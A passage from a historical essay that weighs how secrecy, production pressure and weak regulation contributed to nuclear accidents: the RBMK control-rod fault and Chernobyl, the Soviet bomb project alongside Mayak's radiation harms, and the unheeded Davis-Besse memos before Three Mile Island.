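Reactivity measures how strongly a chain reaction is growing or shrinking. At zero the power is steady, and above zero it rises. Engineers often express reactivity in units of β, the share of neutrons (under 1%) that appear some seconds after a nucleus splits instead of immediately. Below 1β the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, so there is time to move the control rods. Above 1β it can grow without them, and the power can multiply many times in a second.

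Turning all the water in an RBMK to steam would have lowered its reactivity by about 2β when the fuel was fresh. A new core also contained about 240 extra neutron absorbers, which the operators removed as the fuel burned up. Once the core had its normal mixture of old and new fuel, the same loss of water would have raised reactivity by 4β to 5β. In April 1986 Unit 4 had only one of these absorbers left.

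In their safety analysis, the designers had predicted that a major leak would first raise reactivity to 2β and then lower it below zero, so that the reactor would shut itself down. But measurements at the first RBMK, which started up near Leningrad in 1973, eventually showed an effect of about 5β. Shteynberg's commission found that the designers, the operators and the regulator neither gave this result proper weight nor tried to explain it.

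The other fault was in the control rods. Unit 4 had 211, and most of them consisted of a neutron absorber with a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator raised the absorber out of the core, the graphite took its place and kept water out, which made the rod more effective. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when the rod was fully raised, there was 1.25 m of water both above and below the graphite.

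When the rod started to come down, the graphite pushed the lower column of water out of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction sped up at the bottom while the absorber was only beginning to slow it at the top. An emergency shutdown could therefore add reactivity before it removed any, which engineers call the positive scram effect. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, moving at about 0.4 m a second, so the graphite took roughly three seconds to push out the water below it.

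The size of the effect depended on how many rods were already partly inserted, because those began absorbing more neutrons immediately. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which is the reactivity that the inserted rods are holding down, expressed as a number of standard rods. In calculations made after the accident, a shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods quickly removed a lot of reactivity. With 15, the minimum that the rules allowed, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds, and with seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Unit 4 had a margin of six to eight when it exploded.

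### Warnings from 1975 to 1983

The first serious warning came from the Leningrad plant on 30 November 1975. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina reconstruct the events, mostly from published memoirs, in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (2024). The night shift was taking one of Unit 1's two turbines out of service for repairs when an engineer disconnected the wrong generator, the one still running at full load. The reactor shut down automatically. The crew then restarted it with far too few control rods in the core, a fuel channel broke, and radioactive material escaped.

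Officials blamed the accident on a manufacturing defect in the channel. But in May 1976 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also built the Soviet bomb, set up a commission on RBMK safety. Its recommendations concerned the reactivity that steam adds and whether the rods could overcome it in time, and had little to do with defective tubes. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the people involved in 1976 knew the design had caused the accident.

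In 1976 the designers decided to raise the enrichment of the fuel from 1.8% to 2% and to install automatic controls that kept the power more even across the core. The richer fuel wasn't enough, because as it aged the effect of steam again approached 5β. No RBMK received the faster shutdown system until after the Chernobyl accident.

In February 1977 the chief design engineer proposed that an emergency shutdown should also insert the short rods that entered the core from below. According to Shteynberg's commission, the purpose was to offset the reactivity that the other rods added on their way in. If that is right, the designers at least suspected the positive scram effect more than six years before the measurements usually credited with discovering it. Most RBMKs, including Chernobyl Unit 4, never got this change.

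In 1982 fuel failed in Unit 1 at Chernobyl. The IAEA report cites this failure and the Leningrad accident as evidence of major weaknesses in the reactor and its operation, and concludes that the two events led to very limited changes at most.

In November and December 1983, engineers starting up two new reactors, Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4, tested the control rods and measured the positive scram effect in both. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown might add reactivity after a reactor had dropped to half power, for example because one turbine was off. The institute thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". Proposals followed to redesign the rods, to study how the reactor behaved in accidents, and meanwhile to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. Shteynberg's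 commission thought these steps might have prevented the disaster. On the day before it exploded, Unit 4 spent about 19 hours at half power, the last ten with one turbine off.

### The letter of 2 February 1984

The designers, who worked at a Moscow institute known as NIKIET, described the measurements in a letter of 2 February 1984. An enthusiast's website, Forgotten Chernobyl, has published an English translation. The site's introduction attributes the letter to operators at Ignalina, but the translator identifies the sender's post box number, which Soviet nuclear organisations used in place of a name, as NIKIET's. The IAEA report also attributes a letter of that date to NIKIET and gives the same main recommendation, but it lists a different reference number for the letter. The translation is therefore probably of the right document, but its finer details are less certain.

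Y. M. Cherkashov, NIKIET's deputy head, reported that lowering the 24 emergency rods at Ignalina had at first added 0.03β of reactivity, only 3% of the amount at which a reactor runs out of control. Engineers had earlier seen slightly smaller effects from single rods at Chernobyl Units 3 and 4. Cherkashov wrote that the effect would appear only when rods started from the very top and most of the neutrons were near the bottom of the core. In normal operation, dozens of partly inserted rods would also outweigh it, and nobody had ever seen reactivity rise when all the rods went in together. He called it a known phenomenon and said that decisions on it had already been made.

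This was too reassuring. It relied on operators leaving dozens of rods partly inserted, but the operators didn't know that the shutdown system needed them there. The condition about the neutrons also seems to have been wrong. Later reconstructions of Unit 4 just before the explosion show two peaks of neutrons, a larger one high in the core and a smaller one low in it. The incoming rods then shifted the power towards the bottom. An engineer who followed the letter closely could have concluded that the reactor was safe to shut down.

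Cherkashov proposed several repairs. A longer joint between the absorber and the graphite would have removed the water column below the graphite. Rods without graphite would also have removed the problem, if their channels had only a thin film of water on the walls. He described reducing the core's height to 6 m as the radical solution. Until the repairs were made, he suggested that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least 0.5 m inside the core.

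Shteynberg's commission explained that the limit of 150 withdrawn rods would not have been enough, because it would have allowed a reactivity margin of only three to five rods. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If 150 of the 211 rods are out and the other 61 are each 0.5 m into the 7 m core, their combined inserted length equals about four full rods. The rules already required a margin of 15 rods, so the new limit would have helped only if operators kept to both. On its own, it would have permitted a worse configuration than the one in which Unit 4 exploded.

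### What people at Chernobyl knew

Chernobyl had some warning of the danger, although popular accounts often say that secrecy left its managers and operators completely ignorant of it. The letter's mailing list includes Viktor Bryukhanov, the director of Chernobyl, and the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants, and someone had written on the letter that it should go to the whole list. According to the IAEA report, the designers also told every plant with an RBMK that they intended to restrict the withdrawal of rods. The designers never imposed the restriction, the plants didn't add it to their operating instructions, and people apparently forgot about it. Many seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

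It is unclear whether Bryukhanov read the letter or passed it on. The letter described a tiny effect that the designers said they were already dealing with, and did not warn that the emergency button could destroy the reactor.

The operators seem to have been unaware of it. Shteynberg's commission reported that staff at RBMK plants did not know that the reactivity margin determined whether the shutdown system would work. Their instructions treated the margin as a way to keep the power evenly distributed. It wasn't on the list of important quantities to control, and the control room had no continuous display of it. A computer about 50 m away needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

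The secrecy about the 1975 accident was more complete. People who ran RBMK plants did not learn its real causes, which the IAEA report attributes to poor communication between the organisations that operated them. The bomb ministry ran the Leningrad plant, while the Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl. Yusov and colleagues note, however, that Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad at the time, although he didn't witness the accident. He worked at Chernobyl until the early 1980s, first as a shift supervisor and later as deputy head of the department that tested equipment. So at least one experienced person there probably knew that something had gone wrong at Leningrad. But knowing that a fuel channel had burst would not have helped an operator much without knowing why.

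Abolishing secrecy would therefore have directly fixed the failure of 1975 but not that of 1983. After the Leningrad accident in 1975, routine secrecy about incidents kept the cause from the people who needed to know it. After the Ignalina measurements in 1983, the designers circulated their finding, but they understated the danger and nobody made sure that the plants acted on it.

### The test

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 began preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed to a stop. The regional grid controller asked them to postpone the test, so they held the reactor at half power until late that evening. At 00:28 an operator switched from one automatic control system to another, and the power, already falling as planned, dropped to about 30 MW, or 1% of full output.

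Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The operators withdrew more rods to overcome it. They raised the power to 200 MW and decided to go ahead, although the test plan called for 700 MW. They were also running all eight main pumps. The water entering the core was almost boiling but contained very little steam, so a small rise in power could produce a great deal of new steam.

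The test started at 01:23:04, and for about half a minute nothing seemed to require action. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button; investigators never established why. Three seconds later, alarms went off for excessive power and a rapid rise in power. Within nine seconds of the button press, another alarm indicated that fuel channels were rupturing.

The timing suggests that the positive scram effect started the runaway and that steam then made it much worse, but this isn't certain. The designers' institutes ran three computer models, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. Their estimates of the power surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial level. A disturbance in the water flow could also have contributed. INSAG thought the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". It also questioned whether the exact trigger mattered, since several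 design weaknesses could have caused much the same accident.

### What the Soviet delegation left out

Five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research on RBMK safety, told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the rods and the effect of steam were to blame, not the operators. Volkov wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. Later that month, experts at the Ministry of Power also listed the fundamentally faulty rod design among the causes. But in June, Aleksandrov, who was in effect judging his own institute's work, chaired two meetings of a government scientific council that blamed the staff alone.

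In August 1986 Soviet experts presented their account to an international meeting in Vienna. They blamed the operators for "an extremely improbable combination of violations" of the rules. They described how steam had increased the reactivity but didn't mention the fault in the rods. INSAG found the explanation plausible and didn't look for alternatives. Its first report, INSAG-1, appeared that September and largely accepted the Soviet version, although it warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong.

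Western analysts then tried to reproduce the accident from data Soviet experts had provided. The two-peaked pattern of neutrons implied that steam had a weaker effect than they first assumed, and some of them couldn't get the power to rise as fast as in the Soviet account. They looked for another source of reactivity and suggested the control rods. According to the IAEA report, these analysts were apparently the first to suggest the positive scram effect publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged it at another conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987.

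People who had never worked on an RBMK inferred one of its worst faults in about a year, from incomplete data, which is good evidence for the value of outside scrutiny. But they had an explosion to explain, and a fault is much harder to notice in a reactor that seems to be running well.

The concealment probably did little to delay the repairs. The designers clearly knew what needed fixing, since within a month and a half of the accident they had drawn up plans to keep every full-length rod at least 1.2 m inside the core and to double the minimum reactivity margin to 30 rods. The concealment did more harm to foreign understanding of the accident and to the operators, several of whom went to prison.

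### How far were the operators to blame?

In 1992 INSAG withdrew or qualified most of its earlier accusations against the operators.

| What INSAG believed in 1986 | What it concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running the reactor below 700 MW | There was no such rule, though there should have been |
| Running all eight pumps was unsatisfactory | No document forbade it, but some pumps exceeded their flow limit |
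| Blocking the emergency cooling system broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it and had done so; it didn't affect the accident |
| Blocking the shutdown signal from the turbines removed the last chance to save the reactor | The rules required this at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
| The reactivity margin was too low | Correct, and much more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

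Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, spent more than three years in prison and always maintained that the reactor was to blame. He told INSAG that the control system hadn't been working properly when the power collapsed. Shteynberg's commission couldn't find a definite cause for the collapse. Other critics argued that running the test at 200 MW was acceptable because nothing in the normal rules forbade it.

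INSAG disagreed. When the crew couldn't reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot, although they knew the reactor was in a very different state from the one they intended. INSAG called this the most reprehensible of their actions. It also argued that any responsible operator should know not to withdraw nearly all the rods, because even a well-designed rod takes longer to slow the reaction when it starts outside the core.

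Dyatlov's defence is convincing on most of the alleged violations, and the staff couldn't have known that the shutdown button was dangerous. It is weaker on the decision to continue the test at 200 MW, since the plan specified 700 MW and nobody had analysed the test at the lower power. Shteynberg's commission noted that a routine automatic power reduction could have produced similar conditions about an hour later without any mistake by the staff. A different crew might have avoided the accident that night, but the reactors would have remained dangerous.

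### How much did secrecy contribute?

Production pressure is a strong rival explanation, because managers in an open industry can also favor output over safety. The large effect of steam resulted partly from a wish to get more energy from each load of fuel. NIKIET had also designed the shutdown system to avoid sudden stops that would disrupt the electricity supply, so unless the plant lost all power, the system would usually lower the output in a controlled way instead of inserting every rod. Bonuses and penalties encouraged operators to put output ahead of safety, and Yusov and colleagues find the same priority at Leningrad in the 1970s.

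The regulator was also weak. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Soviet regulations required designers to list every way a plant broke the safety rules and get approval for each. The designers of Unit 4 listed none, and the authorities approved the design in 1975. Shteynberg's commission later found breaches of at least nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations, including the one that required a shutdown system to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably.

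Ignorance also played a part. Soviet computers were out of date, and three-dimensional models of an RBMK's behaviour became available only shortly before the accident. The designers knew that the rods could add reactivity, but hadn't worked out how much in the worst conditions. Shteynberg's commission accepted that the designers hadn't understood the result could be a disaster.

Secrecy made each of these problems harder to correct. The public couldn't object when a regulator that wasn't independent approved an unsafe design, and foreign physicists couldn't check calculations they never saw. INSAG thought an independent review would surely have revealed the faults. That is probably true, but the designers found them without one and still didn't fix them. An outside reviewer would have helped more by making the faults hard to ignore than by finding them, provided the reviewer could publish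 the findings or stop the reactor from operating. The American standards agency's handling of Dual EC shows that even public warnings can fail when the people in charge don't have to respond.

The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the claim that secrecy damaged safety work. Secrecy was the main reason that operators didn't know what had caused the Leningrad accident. It probably also contributed to the failure to change the control rods, but less than cost, production targets and a mistaken belief that the problem was minor.

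The repairs were feasible. Engineers replaced the rods with ones that left no water column at the bottom, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. In 1987 and 1988 they tested a separate system of 24 fast rods, which could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. These rods moved through gas in channels cooled by a thin film of water. The RBMK's original technical design had included film-cooled channels, but the designers dropped them because they hadn't tested them enough.

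## Why did the Soviet bomb succeed when Soviet reactor safety failed?

The Soviet Union left a known fault in the RBMK's control rods uncorrected for years, but it built an atomic bomb only four years after Hiroshima. It tested the bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The bomb project was at least as secret as the reactor programme, and some of the same people worked on both. Anatoly Aleksandrov, who chaired the 1986 meetings that blamed Chernobyl's operators, had worked at the plant that made the first bomb's plutonium. If secrecy damaged all technical work equally, the bomb project should have gone badly too.

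The Soviet bomb and Soviet reactor safety are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in either field, because the state, the secrecy and many of the institutions stayed the same while the kind of work changed. The comparison is still far from perfect, since the bomb's makers had urgent orders, huge resources and a lot of foreign help.

### A secret project with outside help

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority and set up a special committee of nine under Lavrenty Beria, the longtime head of the secret police. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that each nuclear plant also had a secret policeman who acted as a kind of deputy director. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about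 half of them finding and mining uranium.

Compartmentation reached almost to the top of the Soviet bomb project. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, read the reports of Soviet spies but couldn't tell most of his colleagues about them. Instead he suggested promising ideas at meetings, and the physicists did their own research. Many of them thought that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for brilliant intuition. Repeating the research wasted some effort but gave the project an independent check on the stolen results.

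The project was never isolated from foreign physics. In 1941 two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kg of uranium, using a paper Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain. The next year Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and correctly inferred a secret project, according to The New York Review of Books' review of Holloway's book. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also reported that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which was a serious problem for a bomb's designers. The Soviet physicists couldn't have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to test.

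Some of the help Soviet bomb engineers received was public. Within days of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of which methods of making bomb material had worked. The report left out how to detonate plutonium, but a Russian translation gave Soviet engineers an outline of the whole project without exposing any spies.

The first Soviet bomb copied the American design. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, estimates that without espionage the Soviets would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, so the spies saved them two or three years. The 1949 test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what a secret programme can do alone.

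The hydrogen bomb is better evidence that secret product work could succeed without a blueprint to copy. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists worked out its modern two-stage design themselves. Just before they tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test of a two-stage bomb, the project's heads wrote to the leadership that they didn't know whether the Americans had had the same idea. The Soviet physicists did know from American tests that very large explosions were possible.

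### A result that Beria could check

Beria distrusted his scientists and couldn't follow their physics. When Aleksandrov showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could know it was real. Aleksandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. But after the 1949 test, he only had to ask a Soviet physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether this one had looked the same.

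The schedule was also easy to check. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain the delay, but nobody seems to have had to explain to Stalin why a plant was irradiating its workers.

Comparing the bomb only with reactor safety is a little misleading, because each programme had to both build a working product and operate safely. The RBMK reactor was a successful product, and the first one ran for 45 years, though with many repairs after Chernobyl. The bomb project also had safety work to do, above all at the Mayak plutonium works near Kyshtym in the Urals.

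### Radiation doses at Mayak

Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948, loaded with all the uranium the project had. *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (Kosenko, 2010), by a physician who treated people exposed to the plant's radiation, describes what followed. It relies partly on memoirs and Russian histories, so some details are uncertain.

Within a day, uranium fuel had fused to the graphite around it. The normal radiation limit was 15 roentgens a year, but the director raised it to 25 for the repair. The reactor's workers all reached the new limit before finishing, so managers asked for volunteers to go back in and also sent soldiers. By January 1949 the reactor's aluminium tubes were corroding and water was soaking the graphite. Beria, Kurchatov and two other leaders decided to save the uranium. The site's male staff and thousands of prisoners removed 39,000 highly radioactive pieces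 of fuel, largely by hand. Kurchatov inspected some himself.

Average doses at Mayak were very high. *Cerebrovascular Diseases in Workers at Mayak PA* gives a mean of 0.59 gray from external gamma rays, and 5% of the workers received more than 2.7 gray. That mean equals almost 30 years of exposure at the usual modern limit for radiation workers. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models using Monte Carlo dosimetry systems with shared errors* reports that the average dose was higher than that of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. It was also much higher than the average at Hanford, the equivalent American plant.

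Ignorance is part of the explanation. Mayak's staff wore film badges from the start, but monitoring of plutonium inside their bodies began only in the 1960s, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers chronically exposed to ionizing radiation*. The badges mean somebody knew the external doses, but the plant's medical department didn't, because the figures were secret and its managers had no access to them until 1954.

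Kosenko describes workers who dug a trench in contaminated ground outside the plant. When they became sick, they and apparently their doctors assumed it was food poisoning, and after several days of treatment the workers went back to the trench. The doctors recognised radiation sickness only later, from changes in the men's skin and blood. Telling the doctors where the men had been digging would have done almost no harm to the bomb project.

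People inside the plant also hid things from their superiors. In March 1953 a shift supervisor, Alexander Karatygin, poured plutonium solution from two containers into one and started a chain reaction. He survived but lost both legs. The receiving container already held five litres that nobody had recorded. An unnamed nuclear official suggested as one explanation that middle managers kept a secret reserve in case they fell short of their targets.

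### The Techa river and the Kyshtym explosion

Mayak's planners intended to put up to 10 curies of radioactive waste a day into the Techa, a small river beside the plant. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.) The actual discharges averaged about 4,300 curies a day and sometimes reached 100,000. Both discharge figures are later estimates, because the outlet had no instruments to measure the flow or its radioactivity. Officials said the instruments were missing because of the need for secrecy, though that may have been partly an excuse.

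No one measured radioactivity in the Techa until July 1951, two and a half years after the discharges began. By then the plant had released most of the nearly three million curies it would eventually discharge. About 27,000 people lived in 39 villages along the river, and most of them drank from it. Plant staff later told Kosenko they had known about the villages and hoped that the river would dilute the waste.

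In December 1952 the authorities banned people from using the river's water, but the orders were secret, so they did little to protect the public. Officials first told villagers that the river carried brucellosis, an animal disease, and later gave other vague reasons. Many villagers saw no reason to change their habits. In the summer of 1953, collective farms installed pumps to irrigate thousands of hectares from the river.

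From 1953 the most radioactive waste went into underground steel tanks, which needed constant cooling. Within a few years, several of the instruments that measured their temperature and level failed. On the afternoon of 29 September 1957, a technician noticed yellow smoke. Four workers went down to look for an electrical fault, found only that it was very hot, turned on the ventilation and left. About an hour later, one tank exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. Its water had evaporated, leaving a mixture of dry nitrates and acetates that behaved like gunpowder.

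The explosion released 20 million curies. About 90% fell on the site, but the wind carried the rest over 23,000 square kilometres where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated the 1,100 people in the four worst villages within two weeks, which cut their dose by a factor of 15. They then waited eight months before starting to move thousands more people, and finished 18 months after the accident. By then, moving them avoided only 6% to 24% of the dose.

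The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the Kyshtym disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as science fiction. When Medvedev spoke at Los Alamos in 1978, the staff spent three hours debating whether radioactive waste could explode. The CIA had known since 1959 that something had happened near Kyshtym but hadn't said so publicly. Soviet authorities admitted the accident only in 1989, according to IChemE, the British institution for chemical engineers. For more than 20 years, people in charge of waste tanks elsewhere had missed a clear warning that such tanks could explode.

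### From the bomb ministry to the power ministry

The civilian reactors came out of the same organisation as the bomb. In 1953 the directorate that had managed the bomb project became part of a new ministry with a deliberately uninformative name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Nikolai Dollezhal, who had designed Mayak's first reactor, ran the institute that later designed the RBMK. Engineers tested RBMK fuel in one of Mayak's reactors. Yefim Slavsky, Mayak's chief engineer during the repairs of 1949, headed the ministry from 1957 until after Chernobyl.

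The bomb ministry designed and built nuclear power stations, while the Ministry of Power and a state committee operated them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. There were exceptions, such as Leningrad. Sonja Schmid's history *Producing Power* (2015) describes two professional cultures. In his review of the book, Wellerstein writes that the physicists and designers of the secretive weapons complex had very different concerns and styles of organisation from the planners and operators who managed the country's electricity.

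Knowledge could have been lost between the designers and the operators. A designer might know which conditions made a reactor dangerous and assume that any competent operator would avoid them. An operator who had trained at coal-fired stations might assume the written instructions were complete. At least one important fact was lost this way, since Chernobyl's operators never learned what had caused the 1975 Leningrad accident.

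The boundary between the ministries probably explains less of the safety failure than it seems to. The bomb ministry's staff ran Mayak and were running the Leningrad reactor when its accident happened. In 1984 the designers' letter about the control rods crossed the boundary, but people on both sides failed to act on it. Putting every plant under the bomb ministry would have brought the operators closer to the designers, but it would also have extended that ministry's secrecy and its habit of putting output first.

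### Which explanations can the comparison rule out?

There are at least five other explanations for why the Soviet bomb succeeded and reactor safety failed. More than one could be true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Can we separate it from secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| A test gives a bomb's makers a clear verdict | Leaders react quickly to obvious failures of any kind and slowly to hidden ones | Partly |
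| The bomb had first call on money and talent | Safety improves once the state has a bomb | Largely |
| Leaders accepted harm to workers and the public | Leaders know about dangers and carry on | Only with help from other countries |
| No independent regulator existed | Faults persist wherever the builders judge their own work | No |
| Cost ruled reactor design | Safety is good where money is plentiful | Yes |

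Cost is the easiest factor to separate from the others. Stalin told Kurchatov that he could ask for whatever he liked. Mayak's chemists used platinum beakers and gold funnels because those metals resisted corrosion, yet in the same workshop people sat on containers of plutonium concentrate because there weren't enough chairs. A shortage of money can't explain such poor safety. It may explain some of the RBMK's design choices, since the reactor had to produce cheap electricity, but generous funding alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

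The rush to build the bomb probably caused much of the early harm at Mayak, and it matters more than secrecy as an explanation. Doses were worst in the early years and fell as safety measures improved. The plant stayed off Soviet maps until 1989, so constant secrecy can't account for that improvement. The rush explains the waste tank explosion less well, because the tank exploded eight years after the first bomb test, when the emergency was over. A lack of talent can't explain the failures at Mayak either, because many of the country's best physicists and chemists were working there.

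The clear-verdict explanation also fits the evidence well. The authorities moved soldiers away within ten hours of the 1957 explosion, which nobody nearby could miss, but took years to react to the invisible contamination of the Techa. Both events were secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference. Even obvious harm didn't always lead to a lasting fix, though. Kosenko lists five accidents between 1953 and 1968, including Karatygin's, in which workers set off a chain reaction.

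Clear test results and secrecy are only partly competing explanations, because secrecy does the most harm when a danger is hard to see. Villagers on the Techa River had no instruments, so they could learn that the water was dangerous only if somebody told them.

Separating secrecy from leaders' acceptance of harm is much harder, because secrecy made harm easier for leaders to accept, and accepting it gave them more to hide. In March 1957 Mayak's head of radiation monitoring outside the plant advised against moving any more people away from the lower Techa. Leaving them there would save at least 70 million roubles, and the ministry agreed. Officials who make such a decision openly have to defend it to the people affected. But the families already moved from the river had signed promises not to reveal where they had come from or why, so they could hardly complain to anyone.

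Hanford was also secret, but its workers received much lower doses of radiation than Mayak's, which suggests that secrecy alone doesn't explain the doses at Mayak. The comparison isn't exact, since Hanford started earlier and its staff had more experience by 1948. Still, both plants made the same material for the same purpose, so the priorities of the people in charge must have mattered a great deal.

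Soviet history doesn't show what an independent regulator would have achieved, because the bomb project had none and the civilian reactors had only a weak one. But the bomb project did have a powerful and suspicious overseer who played a similar role in the work on the bomb itself. He had his own people in every plant and didn't take the scientists' word for anything. Nobody with comparable power was checking whether the reactors were safe.

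## Why did the Davis-Besse warning not reach Three Mile Island?

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water, and about half of its core melted. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had done the same thing 18 months earlier without serious harm. Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), the company that designed both reactors, understood the danger and had written to their colleagues about it. None of this information was classified, but it did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

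### The same fault at two plants

In both reactors, high pressure kept the cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the cooling pipes, held a cushion of steam above some water, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too far. Operators couldn't directly measure how much water was in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This works for most leaks. But if the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, the pressure drops until water boils elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushes water up into the tank, so the level rises while the reactor loses water.

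On 24 September 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse led to a loss of feedwater, the separate water supply that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. Emergency pumps started automatically as the pressure fell, but the operators saw the pressurizer filling and reduced the flow. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), they closed a backup valve about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and because it was new, its fuel gave off less heat after shutdown.

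Three Mile Island's second reactor was close to full power when it lost its feedwater. As at Davis-Besse, the relief valve stuck open and the operators cut the emergency flow, but they took more than two hours to discover the open valve. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The heat of the pipe beyond the valve should have been a clue, but the pipe had been hot for weeks. The operators also stopped all four pumps that circulated water through the core, whereas the crew at Davis-Besse had kept two running. The accident released about 2.5 million curies of radioactive gases, mostly xenon, which the body hardly absorbs, and only about 15 curies of the more dangerous iodine-131.

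Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, blames the mistake on the operators' training. In *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014), he explains that B&W taught operators never to let the pumps fill the pressurizer completely, because without a cushion of steam, a little extra water can raise the pressure sharply. Trainees who broke this rule failed their exam. About a dozen operators at the two plants made the same decision, and all of them thought it was correct. Derivan's explanation is convincing for the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody found the valve for two hours.

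There were warnings before Davis-Besse. In 1971 a Belgian wrote to the American nuclear regulator about misleading pressurizer levels, and in 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland, where the operators noticed within about three minutes. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the Three Mile Island accident, but the company didn't tell its customers.

### What happened to the memos

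B&W sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to Davis-Besse for two days. He testified to the commission (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 1979) that he then presented the event to about thirty colleagues. Afterwards Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, told him that the same action in other circumstances could damage a core. When Davis-Besse had another incident involving the emergency pumps that October, Kelly asked the company's simulator instructors what they taught. They assured him that operators learned to check pressure and temperature as well as level before stopping the pumps.

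On 1 November 1977, Kelly sent a memo to seven people proposing written guidance for customers. He proposed that once the emergency pumps had started, operators should leave them on unless the temperature was steady or falling, the level was rising, and the pressure was above 1,600 pounds per square inch and rising. At Three Mile Island the pressure was falling when the operators cut the flow, so this rule would have forbidden it. Kelly asked the recipients for their thoughts, but he testified that none of them gave him any.

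The only written reply came from Frank Walters, who worked in the department that advised customers and wasn't on Kelly's list. Walters wrote that the operators had acted correctly considering their training. He added that he assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction, and that the training was based on the same assumption. Derivan calls the note a sarcastic put-down. Kelly thought Walters had misunderstood him and didn't reply. He also didn't go back to the instructors, whom he knew and trusted. But Walters had told him the most important fact in the affair, that B&W's training was based on an assumption the Davis-Besse incident had just disproved.

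Derivan also criticises Kelly's memo for asking nobody to make a decision and for not explaining why the level had risen. Both criticisms are fair, although an operator could have followed Kelly's rule without knowing the reason for it.

On 9 February 1978 Dunn wrote a more forceful memo to Jim Taylor, the head of licensing, warning that if Davis-Besse had been at full power with well-used fuel, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that part of the core would have been uncovered. B&W had a form for bringing safety concerns to management's attention. Kelly hadn't used it because he wasn't sure there was a real danger, and Dunn hadn't because he expected a memo to be enough. Taylor thought the matter belonged with the customer department. Dunn agreed on revised wording with somebody from that department, whom he couldn't later identify with confidence, and recorded the agreement in a second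 memo on 16 February. He and Kelly assumed that the instructions would now go out.

Nobody sent the plants instructions based on Dunn's rule. On 3 August Donald Hallman, a manager in the customer department, wrote to Bruce Karrasch, who ran the engineering unit responsible for making the plant's parts work together. Hallman asked whether a spike in pressure could damage the system if the pumps kept running until it was full of water, and whether water rushing out through the relief valve could damage the pipes and tank beyond. He also pointed out that the existing policy might allow the core to be uncovered. Dunn thought the questions were worth checking but much less serious than an uncovered core. The memo listed him as a recipient, but he testified that he hadn't seen it before the accident. Karrasch later told Dunn that he had told the customer department to go ahead, but didn't say when.

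Kelly worked in Karrasch's unit and had sent his original memo to seven people, including Karrasch and Hallman. In nine months the warning had passed through three departments and returned to the one where it started.

According to *Designations from the President's Commission Deposition of Bert M. Dunn* (1979), Dunn took the two memos out of his files about a day after the accident. On 4 April, a week after the accident, B&W sent its customers instructions based on the memos. It softened the rule on 17 April because some plant owners worried about filling the system when there was no leak. Hallman's concern was therefore real, but B&W took only two weeks to deal with it once the matter was urgent.

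### The regulator and the Tennessee Valley Authority

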